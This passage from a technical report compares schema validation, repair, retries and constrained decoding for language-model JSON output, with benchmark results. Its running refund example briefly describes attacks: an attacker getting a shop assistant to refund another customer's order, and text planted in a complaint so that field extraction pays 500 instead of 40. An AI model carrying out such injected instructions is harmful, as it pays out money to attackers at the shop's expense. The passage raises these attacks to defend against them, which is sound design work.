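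JSON repair relies on guesses like these. Suppose the refund reaches the token limit after `"amount":4`, before the model finishes writing 40.00. Adding a closing brace produces a valid refund of 4 dollars. If generation stops before the amount field, the same repair produces an object that Stripe would treat as a full refund. A schema check after the repair would catch the missing field but not the incorrect amount. Or suppose the model writes `40,00`, with the decimal comma used in much of Europe, which is not a valid JSON number. One repair program might delete the comma and get 4000, while another might keep only the 40.

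Thomson and Schinazi are more concerned with long-term effects. If receivers accept faulty messages, senders have little reason to fix them, new receivers have to accept the same faults, and the faults become part of the standard in practice. For example, some servers closed the connection when the opening message of TLS, the web's encryption protocol, ended with an empty extension. These servers were so common that other developers had to arrange their messages to avoid the bug. Thomson and Schinazi prefer fatal errors, which ensure that faults get attention, and error messages that reach whoever made the mistake.

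Part of this applies to models. Nobody can fix one malformed output the way they would fix a bug, but a developer who logs every rejection can see that the token limit is too low or that a new model version fails more often. Silently repairing the outputs hides both problems. The shop can also return the error to the model and ask it to try again, or pass the case to staff.

The Internet Architecture Board's advice against tolerance has acknowledged limits. It assumes that people can update the software at both ends, and the board approved it broadly but not unanimously. Strictness can also fail in practice. The original standard for BGP, the protocol by which networks exchange routes, required a router to reset its session after an invalid update. Many implementers ignored that rule, and a later standard replaced it with precise instructions for different errors. A shop could similarly specify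 that its parser removes the formatting marks that models often put around JSON and rejects every other deviation.

### Full recognition, and two parsers for one text

Language-theoretic security (LangSec), a school of security research, has a stricter rule, summarised in the slogan "Full Recognition Before Processing!" The developer defines the acceptable inputs with a grammar, and a parser accepts or rejects the whole input before any other code acts on it. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, contrasts this with *shotgun parsing*, in which programmers scatter checks through the processing code. The shop's code would be an example of shotgun parsing if it marked order 1042 as refunded and only then found the word "forty" in the amount.

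Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, from January 2015 to June 2016. They estimate that better design of its input handling would have prevented 35 of them, including 13 that they attribute to shotgun parsing and 11 to the processing of invalid input. They advocate the method and made these estimates in hindsight, but the flaws were real and the library's developers were specialists. They also oppose silent correction, because an attacker can write input that looks harmless to a filter and becomes malicious only after the program has "corrected" it.

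Full recognition fails if two programs read the same input differently. On Android phones, a Java component verified the signature on an app package, and a C++ component installed the package. The two interpreted the package's ZIP format differently, so an attacker could have the phone verify one set of contents and install another. The eventual fix included using the same parser for both.

JSON offers a simple way to reproduce this with the refund:

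`{"action":"refund","order_id":"1042","amount":40.00,"amount":400.00}`

Some JSON parsers keep the first value of a repeated field and others keep the last. Suppose the model's output lists the amount as 40 dollars and then again as 400. If the shop's checking code keeps the first value and its payment code keeps the last, the shop approves 40 dollars and pays 400. The developer can prevent this by parsing the text once and passing only the parsed values to later code. Constrained decoding doesn't remove the need for this, because the engine's automaton and the shop's library are separate parsers. Filters that read a command differently from the shell that runs it have the same weakness.

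Complex languages make the problem worse. No algorithm can always determine whether two context-free grammars accept the same inputs, so Momot and colleagues recommend the simpler deterministic ones, which are enough for JSON. For still more complex input languages, LANGSEC's *The Tower of Babel* warns that even recognising valid input may be undecidable, in which case no amount of validation code will secure the program. A shop that lets the model write Python can check the syntax but cannot determine in general what the code will do, so it has to limit what the code can reach.

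LangSec makes no assumptions about who or what produced the input, so it applies equally to random errors and to hostile text. It doesn't cover text that is valid but still harmful. *LangSec revisited* (Poll, 2018) uses the term *forwarding flaws* for cases where an application passes malicious input to another system, which parses it correctly and does what its designers intended, but for the wrong person. SQL injection is one example, and the refund of order 2077 resembles it. Poll asks whether to blame the application for careless forwarding or the database for offering such a powerful interface, and answers that people often don't understand the consequences of the interface they chose. A narrower interface leaves the application less to control, but if the application uses one that accepts any SQL query, Poll holds it responsible for keeping malicious input from changing what the query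 does.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Legal scholars have asked a version of Poll's question too. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent the accident whenever prevention costs less than the expected loss. Calabresi's principle determines who pays, and the payer then decides where the check should go.

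For order 2077, the shop is the cheapest avoider. It can compare the order's owner with the logged-in customer in a few lines of code, while the model provider or the payment company would need every shop's order and login records. For "forty", the provider is probably the cheapest avoider, because one engine can enforce the format for all its customers.

The principle also implies that some errors are not worth preventing. Suppose a check on refund amounts costs 1,000 dollars a year to maintain, and once in 10,000 refunds the model writes 400.00 instead of 40.00, which costs the shop 360 dollars. A shop with 5,000 refunds a year loses 180 dollars a year on average and should accept the loss, but at 100,000 refunds the average loss rises to 3,600 dollars and the shop should add the check.

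An attacker makes this calculation unreliable because the error rate is no longer a fixed property of the model. Someone who discovers that the assistant refunds other people's orders will repeat the trick, so past losses are a poor guide to future ones. The attacker could avoid the harm at no cost by not attacking, but nobody can collect from a person they can't find, so the loss has to fall on a party that a court or a contract can reach. If it is unclear which of these parties could prevent the harm most cheaply, Calabresi would choose the one best able to bargain with the others. That could well be the model provider, which already has a contract with each developer.

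### The case for checks upstream

Most of these arguments favour putting the check in the shop's own code, but they depend on the shop's developer remembering to write it. If 10,000 developers each have a 95% chance of doing so, about 500 products will have no check. Adding the check once to a framework or an inference engine protects every product that installs the update. SQL injection persisted long after parameterised queries became available, which supports the concern that some developers will leave out protections they have to add themselves.

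Writers who favour the endpoint concede much of this. Saltzer and colleagues note that it may be less efficient overall for every application to provide its own early checks. Meyer thinks that when many callers need the same special treatment, the shared routine should supply it. The Eiffel language monitors preconditions by default, and according to its tutorial, even a careless or hurried developer benefits from the contracts in someone else's library. For parsing, Momot and colleagues recommend tools that generate parsers from a grammar, because this shifts responsibility for correctness to the specialists who build the tools.

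But a shared check can fail for everyone if it lacks the necessary information. PHP, a language for building websites, once had a setting called `magic_quotes` that put a backslash before certain characters in all incoming data. Poll explains that this could not work because the same text might end up in a SQL query, a web page or a file path, each of which needs different treatment, and the setting took effect before anyone knew which. PHP's developers removed it in 2012. Poll contrasts it with web templates at Google, which also relieve developers of having to remember but add the right protection when the program inserts a value into a page and the context is known. An inference engine, like `magic_quotes`, lacks the information it would need to check order 2077.

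Sharing also concentrates risk. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to minimise the mechanisms that all users depend on, because it is harder to certify a mechanism to every user's satisfaction than to the satisfaction of a few. An engine that silently ignored a maximum amount would expose every shop that relied on it.

A framework can nevertheless require a check that it cannot write itself. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *fail-safe defaults* is to refuse access unless something explicitly permits it, because people notice a mistaken refusal quickly, while a mistaken approval may go unnoticed. A framework built this way would not run a refund tool until the developer had supplied a function to approve or refuse each call, and it would give that function the customer's identity directly from the login session. The toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic examined have the opposite default. A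 developer in a hurry could still supply a function that approves everything, but a colleague reviewing the code would spot that more easily than a missing check.

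## Schema validation after generation, compared with constrained decoding

The function that approves or refuses a refund runs on finished text, so unlike an inference engine, it can read the whole output and query the shop's database before deciding. If the output fails a check, the shop's code can reject it, prompt the model again or try to repair it.

### Layers of validation

Developers usually start with the checks that take little compute, and the later ones depend on them, since code can't compare an amount with a price until it has parsed the amount. The table below assumes that the schema also requires a list of the refunded items with their prices, and that the shop allows automatic refunds of up to 50 dollars.

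| Layer | Rule for the refund | Failure caught |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | The text is one complete JSON object | Output cut off after `"amount":40` |
| Types and required fields | The amount is present and is a number | "forty"; a missing amount |
| Value ranges | The amount is above 0 and at most 50 | 400.00 for 40.00 |
| Rules across fields | The amount equals the sum of the listed prices | 400.00, if the listed price is 40.00 |
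| Lookups against live data | The logged-in customer placed the order, the prices match its record, and nobody has refunded the item | Order 2077; 400.00; a repeated refund |

The parser accepts "forty" because a word in quotation marks is a valid JSON string. The range check rejects 400.00 but would miss 45.00. The sum rule catches 45.00 too, unless the model also listed the price as 45.00. In that case, only a comparison with the order record reveals the error.

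JSON Schema can express the first three layers and some rules across fields, such as requiring a photograph when the reason is "damaged". It can't express arithmetic, so it can't require a total to equal a sum. Developers write such rules in ordinary code, often with Pydantic, a Python library in which a class defines the expected fields and functions attached to it compare them. Verma (2026) points out in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* that these functions have no counterpart in JSON Schema, so an engine can't enforce them during decoding.

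The developer also has to choose how strict each layer is. By default, Pydantic converts the string "40.00" to a number and ignores fields the schema doesn't define. The conversion is harmless here, but if the model adds `"currency":"EUR"` and the code drops the field, the shop refunds 40 dollars to someone who is owed 40 euros.

In some fields, few errors are schema errors. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026) checks model-written electronic circuits at four levels, and only three circuits from GPT-4o mini, or 2%, failed at the schema level. Short-circuited sources and missing ground connections are properties of the whole circuit, which a grammar does not describe. One of the three failures contained a relay, a component type outside the schema. Constrained decoding would have forced the model to name a permitted type, hiding the problem. Validation rejects such an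 output, so the developer finds out that the schema is too narrow.

### Retrying after a failed check

In a typical retry loop, the code sends the model its rejected output and the validation error, such as "amount: expected a number", with a request for a corrected version. The loop stops after a fixed number of failed tries.

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

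1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.9 and k = 3, the chance of getting a valid output is 1 − 0.001 = 0.999. Every request needs one call, one in ten needs a second and one in a hundred needs a third, so the average is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11 calls. For an agent that makes 50 tool calls in a row, the chance that all 50 are valid rises from about 0.5% without retries to 95% with them.

In practice, retries fail much more often than they would if each try were independent. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, NeurIPS 2025) tested models on 9,558 real schemas. In one test, the model started again from scratch after each invalid output, up to five times. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on the first try for 91% of the schemas. Six independent tries at that rate would all fail about once in two million, so every schema should have ended with a valid output. About 3%, roughly 300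 schemas, still had no valid output after the sixth try.

The formula fails because some requests are harder than others. Suppose 5 requests in 100 always fail and the other 95 succeed 94.7% of the time. The first-try success rate is still 90%, but allowing three tries raises the overall success rate to only 95%, and further tries can't raise it above that.

An error message can also make a retry more likely to succeed than the first try. Verma ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models through a three-step question-answering pipeline, with a schema in the prompt for each step and up to three retries. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 475 of its first attempts because it wrapped the JSON in a Markdown code fence (lines of backticks that mark text as code). Yet 240 of the second attempts passed, and 451 of the 475 steps eventually succeeded, whereas the formula with p = 0 predicts that every retry would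 fail. The other eight models passed about 91% of their first attempts, and retries fixed all but one of their 229 failures.

Verma always included the error message, so these results can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of trying again. Lee and colleagues tested retries with and without this feedback. On GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields, feedback raised Gemini's final success rate from 87.9% to 94.2%. On configuration files for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many servers, retries without feedback already reached 99.9%, and feedback added nothing.

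The error message has to describe the right problem. In all 24 steps that Haiku never completed, the same field exceeded its length limit on every attempt. While the output was still fenced, the validator reported only a parse error, so in 23 of those steps the model was told about the length just once before it ran out of attempts. Verma suggests removing the fence before writing the message, but hasn't tested whether this helps. Sometimes changing the schema is the better fix. When Verma rechecked stored outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.6 against higher length limits, all 18 that had failed for length passed. The shop can raise its limits too if its database has room for the longer text.

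Retries suit malformed output better than failed lookups. If the code replies that order 2077 belongs to another customer, the model may pass this on to an attacker, who then knows that the order exists and can ask about 2078. Refusing the refund and logging the attempt is safer. The retry loop also accepts the first output that passes validation, even if it is wrong. If the model outputs 400.00 and the error message gives a maximum of 50, the next output may be 50.

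### Silent repair

The code can instead alter the output until it passes. Removing a Markdown fence is among the safest repairs because it leaves the content unchanged. Even so, when Verma removed the fences from 681 failed outputs, only 48% passed. Nearly all the others had a field that was too long. A developer who doesn't validate the outputs again after removing the fences would send the invalid ones on to the next program.

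Extracting individual fields from broken JSON is riskier. *Constraint-First Reasoning* (2026), which describes a method for solving mathematical problems, reports malformed JSON in 3.2% of calls at one stage. The code then uses regular expressions to search the text for the fields it needs, and this partial recovery handles three quarters of the cases. In a mathematics test, a wrongly extracted field makes at most one answer wrong.

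In the refund example, an attacker could exploit the same repair. *Constraint-First Reasoning* lists special characters copied from the problem text as one cause of malformed output. Suppose the refund object has a reason field before the amount, the reason quotes the customer, and the attacker's complaint contains the text `"amount": 500`. If the model copies this without escaping the quotation marks, the JSON is invalid and a strict parser would stop the refund. A regular expression that looks for the first amount would find the attacker's 500 instead of the model's 40.

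*INSURE-Dial* (2026), a benchmark for checking conversations for compliance, treats invalid JSON as an empty answer that scores zero. The shop's equivalent is to pay nothing and hand the case to staff.

### JSONSchemaBench

A developer can leave part of this work to the inference engine only if the engine supports the schema. For *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 schemas from real software, including function signatures, Kubernetes configuration files and GitHub projects. They tested four open-source engines (Guidance, llama.cpp, Outlines and XGrammar) and the structured-output modes of OpenAI and Google's Gemini.

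An engine's *declared coverage* is the share of schemas it accepts without an error. Its *empirical coverage* is the share for which it also produces a valid output. The table gives both percentages for three of the collections.

| Engine | Function signatures | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100 / 90 | 100 / 38 | 100 / 13 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 | 79 / 69 | 60 / 41 |
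| llama.cpp | 98 / 95 | 77 / 57 | 61 / 39 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 79 / 52 | 69 / 28 |
| Outlines | 99 / 95 | 72 / 29 | 47 / 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 | 13 / 12 | 9 / 9 |
| Gemini | 86 / 86 | under 1 | under 1 |

The open-source engines and the unconstrained baseline ran Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, so the unconstrained figures are low by current standards. OpenAI and Gemini ran their own models. The researchers generated one output per schema and counted it as a failure if compiling or generating took more than 40 seconds. Timeouts account for most of Outlines' low scores.

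The refund schema resembles the function signatures, which every engine handled fairly well. On the largest GitHub schemas in the table, the best engine produced valid output for only 41%. OpenAI's mode rejected 91% of those schemas but produced valid output for all it accepted. Developers can deal with that more easily than with XGrammar's result, because a rejected schema raises an error before the product launches.

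Geng and colleagues also ran the open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with valid and invalid examples in 43 feature categories. An engine is *over-constrained* if it blocks a valid example and *under-constrained* if it allows an invalid one. The numbers below are the number of categories in which each fault occurred at least once.

| Engine | Error when compiling | Over-constrained | Under-constrained |
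|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| llama.cpp | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| Outlines | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 5 | 38 |

XGrammar rarely rejected a schema, but it often failed to enforce part of one. Geng and colleagues consider this a legitimate strategy if the developers are open about it, because the model may follow the unenforced rule anyway. For the shop, however, this means the model may exceed a maximum set in the schema.

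On the function signatures, constrained decoding was faster than unconstrained generation with Guidance but slower with llama.cpp's grammar or Outlines. Llama 3.1 8B took 15 milliseconds per token without constraints, 6 with Guidance, and about 30 with either of the other two. When the schema leaves only one possible continuation, such as the name of the next field, Guidance inserts the text without running the model. Outlines also took 3.5 seconds to compile a typical schema. XGrammar ran on different inference software, where it took 67 milliseconds per token and Guidance took 37.

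Guidance did best on most of these measures. Two of the benchmark's authors, Moskal and Nori, develop its engine, LLGuidance. The schemas are public, so others can repeat the test. The engine versions tested all date from late 2024.

### Constrained decoding against validation with feedback

Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same schemas. They ran each provider's structured-output mode once per schema. They also ran the models without constraints, validated the output and sent any errors back for up to five retries.

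| Model | Structured-output mode | Unconstrained, first try | After retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 50.2% in 1.7 s | 86% | 94% in 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% in 1.9 s | 91% | 98% in 3.1 s |

Reported coverage is as low as 50% for popular constrained engines, against 95% for validation with feedback, which typically takes one to three seconds longer per schema. For GPT-5 nano with reasoning switched on, the published breakdown by collection implies higher averages, of about 64% for constrained decoding and 98% for validation with feedback.

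Retries explain little of the gap, even though the validated outputs got six tries and the structured mode got one. The first unconstrained try already beat the structured mode by 36 points on GPT-5 nano and by 13 on Gemini. Much of the difference probably comes from schemas that the structured modes don't support. Validation avoids this problem because mature libraries check nearly the whole JSON Schema standard.

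How much this matters depends on whether the developer can change the schema. The benchmark's schemas describe existing configuration files and data formats, and were not written for these modes. A shop writes its own refund schema and can use only the supported features. On the function signatures, GPT-5 nano's structured mode reached 97.0% and the feedback loop 98.8%, so the loop's advantage for a case like the refund is under two points. A company that has to produce Kubernetes files can't simplify the schema, and there structured mode reached 59.9% and the feedback loop 99.9%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark weights every schema equally, although real use may concentrate on the kinds that constrained engines handle better or worse.

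The retry results also depend on JSON being familiar. Lee and colleagues note that models have seen a great deal of it in training and that constrained decoding may remain valuable for new or unusual languages. If the chance of valid output is p, blind retries need 1/p tries on average. That is 1.1 tries when p = 0.9, but about ten million for Nie and colleagues' model, which had about one chance in ten million of writing a valid string of balanced brackets. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) shows that even simple constrained tasks can be computationally intractable without a verifier, and that checking whether an unfinished text can still be completed, as a constrained engine does at every token, can remove the difficulty.

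Neither method's coverage figure measures whether the output is right. The company behind Outlines, .txt, objects to such benchmarks because a response can comply with the schema and still be wrong. The point is correct, although the company has a commercial interest in making it and its engine scored poorly in Geng and colleagues' test. An output that wrongly refunds order 2077 would count as a success for both methods.

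A developer can also combine the two methods by constraining the output, then validating it and retrying if something fails. Lee and colleagues' table has no row for this combination.

### Engines in 2026

Engines have become much faster since these tests. Li and colleagues report that XGrammar-2 compiles most of the benchmark's schemas within a millisecond. Enforcement has improved less. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DConstrain*, tested a recent version of XGrammar on 305 schemas that their own compiler had rejected because it doesn't fully support rules requiring a value to match exactly one of several descriptions, or all of them. XGrammar accepted 298, and for 124 of those the researchers found a complete JSON text that the engine allowed but the schema forbade. One schema required a value to match exactly one of several types, including "integer" and "number", but the engine accepted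 0, which is both.

All 305 schemas combine descriptions in one of these ways, so the result doesn't measure how often XGrammar fails on other schemas. It shows that an engine can accept a schema without enforcing all of it. The paper's own compiler is for diffusion language models, which fill in several tokens at once. It handled 81.4% of the 5,754 schemas tested and rejected most of the rest because they used unsupported features.

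*Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) describes a different failure, in which some grammar-based methods produced almost perfect JSON syntax but often failed to satisfy the schema. Raising the limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made little difference, because the decoder kept opening new objects and lists. Each was allowed, but nothing guided the decoder towards an ending. The proposed method favours tokens that bring the output closer to completion.

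These results strengthen the case for validating after generation, though none of them repeats Lee and colleagues' comparison with current models.

### What providers' modes support

The providers' own modes changed more than the benchmark suggests. In late 2024, according to Geng and colleagues, OpenAI's mode did not support patterns, numeric limits or limits on list length. OpenAI's current guide lists all three, along with formats such as dates and email addresses. In *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, Google announced support for numeric limits and for rules about extra fields. On the GitHub schemas with 30 to 100 fields, Gemini's coverage was under 1% in Geng and colleagues' test and 75.7% in Lee and colleagues', although the two teams may have prepared the schemas differently.

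OpenAI still requires a schema to have an object at the top level, mark every field as required and forbid extra fields. A developer can imitate an optional field by letting its value be null. A schema can have at most 5,000 fields and ten levels of nesting. The guide lists `anyOf`, which accepts a value that fits at least one of several descriptions, but not `oneOf`, which requires exactly one match.

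Some omissions have a theoretical basis. A rule that all items in a list must differ requires the engine to store every earlier item, which no context-free grammar can do in general. According to a case study published by JSON Schema, the project behind the standard, most tools support only a subset or validate afterwards because rules vary in how hard they are to enforce. Lee and colleagues' claim that numeric limits are also beyond context-free grammars seems too strong, since the amounts from 0.01 to 50.00 with two decimals form a finite list and OpenAI's mode now accepts such limits.

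Constrained decoding can also restrict the order of fields. JSON treats an object's fields as unordered, but OpenAI and Google both produce them in the order of the schema. For ordinary models, which write from left to right, this lets the developer put the reason before the amount. Cao and colleagues found that a fixed order can reduce accuracy in diffusion models. When they allowed any order, one model's accuracy on a tool-calling test rose from 72.7% to 81.6% and another's from 37.3% to 81.6%. Every output was valid in both settings.

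Anthropic introduced its mode as a public beta in November 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026, with support for more complex schemas, according to *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). In an early version of its *Structured outputs* page, Anthropic promised developers "No need to validate and retry tool calls". The example was a booking system that needs a number of passengers but might otherwise receive the word "two", which is the same kind of error as "forty". The promise is reasonable for types, but it doesn't cover the lookups or rules outside the supported subset.

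Providers and their tools handle unsupported rules differently. AWS says that Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service, immediately returns an error if a schema contains one. According to a test file in Pydantic's agent framework, a helper function from Anthropic instead moves unsupported rules into the field descriptions. If it moved the 50-dollar maximum, the model could still read the limit, but the engine would no longer enforce it. The shop's code therefore has to validate the output against the original schema, not the converted one.

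## Experiments on whether schema-valid output is correct

Several groups have compared schema-valid outputs with known answers to measure how often the outputs are wrong. Some have also tested whether requiring a format makes a model's answers worse. If it does, the schema causes some of the errors that it can't detect.

### Wrong values in valid objects

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every field of the resulting JSON with a checked answer. Most of the texts were Wikipedia passages, and the rest were document pages and meeting recordings, which every model received as text. One question asks whether two film directors have the same nationality, and the model has to find each director's nationality in a different passage.

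The table gives results for five of the models. Complex schemas count for more in these averages.

| Model | Fits the schema | Fields exactly right | Whole object exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 46.9% |
| Schematron-8B | 98.7% | 73.1% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.2% | 79.6% | 49.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 96.5% | 80.4% | 50.8% |

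GLM-4.7 broke the schema most often of these five models but got the most objects entirely right. A developer who chose between it and Schematron-8B by validity alone would pick the less accurate model. The last two columns differ so much because one wrong field makes the whole object wrong. If an object has four fields and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right only 41% of the time.

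The scoring is strict, so "United States" counts as wrong if the expected answer is "American", and correct list items count as wrong if they are out of order. When Singh and colleagues gave partial credit for shared words, GPT-5.4's score rose to 86.9%. Strict scoring suits some receiving programs, since a search for "United States" finds nothing in a database that stores "American", but a person would accept many of these answers. The researchers also switched reasoning off where they could, so the same models might do better with it on. Scores differed more between sources than between leading models. The best exact-match score was 83.0% on the Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on the document pages and 23.7% on the much longer meeting transcripts.

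*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) describes the errors that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and three other models made. The models overlooked information, copied the wrong text, attached names to unrelated fields, and miscalculated values that required some reasoning. In the refund example, the model might copy the price of the item listed next to the broken one.

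### Five business tasks and 5,400 runs

*Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks closer to the shop's. The model had to extract fields from invoices and complaints, write SQL queries, summarise reports, answer questions about company policy with supporting quotations, and decide how to handle support requests. The researchers wrote 300 cases and ran each one three times through six Python implementations, for a total of 5,400 runs. One implementation used only the provider's client library, and the other five used the frameworks PydanticAI, LangGraph, DSPy, CrewAI and Agno. All six called GPT-4o mini, an older small model.

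A program scored each output from 0 to 1 and flagged any that scored below 0.99. The last column below is an estimate from the published averages, which imply that invalid outputs scored zero.

| Task | Schema-valid outputs | Flagged as imperfect | Share flagged | Average score when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy questions | 609 | 370 | 61% | about 0.96 |
| Extraction | 1,194 | 642 | 54% | about 0.84 |
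| Support requests | 551 | 175 | 32% | about 0.79 |
| SQL | 600 | 94 | 16% | about 0 |
| Summaries | 737 | 9 | 1% | about 0.8 |

The scorer flagged 35% of the valid outputs, but the share flagged is a poor guide to how serious the errors were. A typical flagged policy answer lost only a few hundredths of a point, while a typical flagged invoice had roughly one field in six wrong. SQL had the second-lowest share flagged, but its flagged queries got no credit at all, because they ran without an error but returned a different result from the correct query.

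These counts are not confirmed error rates, because the 0.99 threshold flags even trivial differences and nobody had reviewed the flagged outputs by hand when Shapiro and colleagues published. The documents were also synthetic and cleaner than real invoices, which probably made the tasks easier.

Adding more checks in code helped only slightly. With PydanticAI, validators written for each task raised the average score from 0.966 to 0.973 on policy questions and from 0.920 to 0.933 on support requests. The SQL score stayed at 0.867. A validator can reject a query that would delete data, but without the correct result it can't easily detect one that counts the wrong month's sales.

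The rate of valid output also differed widely between implementations in this run. PydanticAI, LangGraph and DSPy produced valid output almost every time, the plain client library and Agno 38.8% of the time, and CrewAI 32.8%. Shapiro and colleagues attribute this to how the implementations connect the schema to the model, but a fault in the run seems more likely. The plain client's validity was exactly 33.3% on three of the five tasks, and Agno and CrewAI also had several results of 33.3%. Each case ran three times, so this rate would result if one round worked and the other two failed throughout. In a smaller test, with five cases per task and a single round, the plain client's output was valid every time on the first call.

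The comparison between frameworks is therefore unreliable, but the flagged counts are more trustworthy. Nearly three quarters of the valid outputs came from the three implementations that worked throughout. Valid outputs from the plain client also scored about the same as theirs on extraction, roughly 0.92.

### Small models and silent errors

Constrained decoding can turn an error that a parser would detect into one that it can't. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) measured this on three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each model attempted 1,000 short problems, such as two-step sums and tracking who holds a key. Ray prompted the models for JSON in one setting and, in another, had the engine enforce a schema that allowed only the answer.

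| Per 1,000 outputs | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 120 | 110 |
| Valid but wrong | 495 | 889 |
| Invalid | 385 | about 0 |

Validity rose from 61.5% to 100%, but the number of usable right answers fell slightly. Nearly all the outputs that a parser would have rejected became valid but wrong answers. A retry loop would have tried again after each of those 385 rejections, but under enforcement there are no rejections to trigger a retry. Some of the rejected outputs contained the right answer in broken JSON. If those count as correct, accuracy was 19.7% with the request and 11.0% with enforcement.

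SmolLM2, one of the three models, did better with enforcement because it often produced broken JSON without it. Ray also tested a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy fell from 39.0% to 23.7%. These are weak models on artificial puzzles, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a hosted model would perform.

Ray's second experiment is closer to the refund example. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into tool calls with a date, time, duration, attendee and topic. All its calls were valid JSON, whether the format was only requested or the engine enforced the schema. The model got 91.5% of the calls right when the format was only requested and 48.0% when the schema was enforced. Of the 104 wrong calls under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration. In one case the user asked for 30 minutes and the model wrote 180, which a calendar would accept.

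Almost every error was in the same field, so the cause is probably specific to how this model and engine handle that number rather than a general loss of ability, but Ray did not isolate it. The risk for a developer is the same whatever the cause, because a test that counted only valid calls would have scored both versions at 100%. Checking a few hundred calls against known answers, with and without enforcement, would have exposed the problem before launch.

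### Whether a required format harms reasoning

The argument over whether output formats hurt reasoning began in 2024, when *Let Me Speak Freely?* by Tam and colleagues reported that models lose accuracy when they have to reason inside a format such as JSON. The company behind Outlines, .txt, replied that the paper had compared constrained and unconstrained runs unfairly. Later researchers separated two possible causes. A prompt that asks for JSON may change how the model approaches the problem, and the mask that blocks invalid tokens may then change the answer further.

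In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) attribute most of the accuracy lost in structured output to the prompt's request for a format. They gave six open-weight models mathematics problems, science questions and logic puzzles, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant loss, 36 showed that loss before any enforcement. They also counted right answers inside malformed output, so their figures measure reasoning more than whether a program could use the output.

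Reddy and colleagues blame the mask. They tested six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Their schema had a field before the answer where the models could write out their reasoning. The first three columns of numbers below come from their test of the two causes. The last comes from their main results, which count an answer only if it is both correct and schema-valid.

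| Model | No format | JSON requested | JSON enforced | JSON requested, valid answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% | 47.0% |

Requesting JSON lowered these four models' accuracy by at most 5.2 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 28. These results conflict less with those of Lee and colleagues than they appear to, because the last two columns are almost equal. When JSON was only requested, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 70.8% of the problems, but only 47.0% were both right and in valid JSON. A system whose parser rejects everything else would get about as many usable answers whether JSON was requested or enforced. Enforcement reduces the number of usable answers only in comparison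 with a system that can recover the right answer from badly formatted text.

The same distinction explains a proof by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, that masking can't hurt under certain conditions. Suppose the prompt and the model's reasoning are fixed, and the correct answer satisfies the schema. At each token of that answer, the engine divides the model's probability by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens, which is at most 1. Over the whole answer this gives

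P(correct answer with the mask) = P(correct answer without it) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × ... × Zₙ)

Dividing by a number no greater than 1 can't lower the probability, but masking still introduces bias among valid outputs. In the earlier example with first tokens A and B, masking raises the probability of the valid output starting with B from 0.09 to only 0.1, while exact conditioning would raise it to about 0.91.

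Two of the conditions limit what the proof shows. Nguyen and colleagues count a right answer in the wrong format as wrong, so the proof gives no credit for the wrongly formatted answers that Reddy and colleagues count as right in the "JSON requested" column. The reasoning also has to be the same with and without the mask. If the model reasons inside a JSON field, the mask is active while it reasons, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could then be positive or negative.

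In their experiments, models given the same prompt and output format did at least as well with constraints as without. The most consistent gains came from restricting the answer itself, for example to exactly four letters when the task was to join the last letters of four names. A refund schema that lists only the customer's own orders restricts the answer in the same way, but it can hide an invalid request from the shop. If a customer asks about order 2077 and the schema permits only 1042, the model may refund 1042, and the shop never sees the mismatch that would have made it refuse.

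### Differences between models

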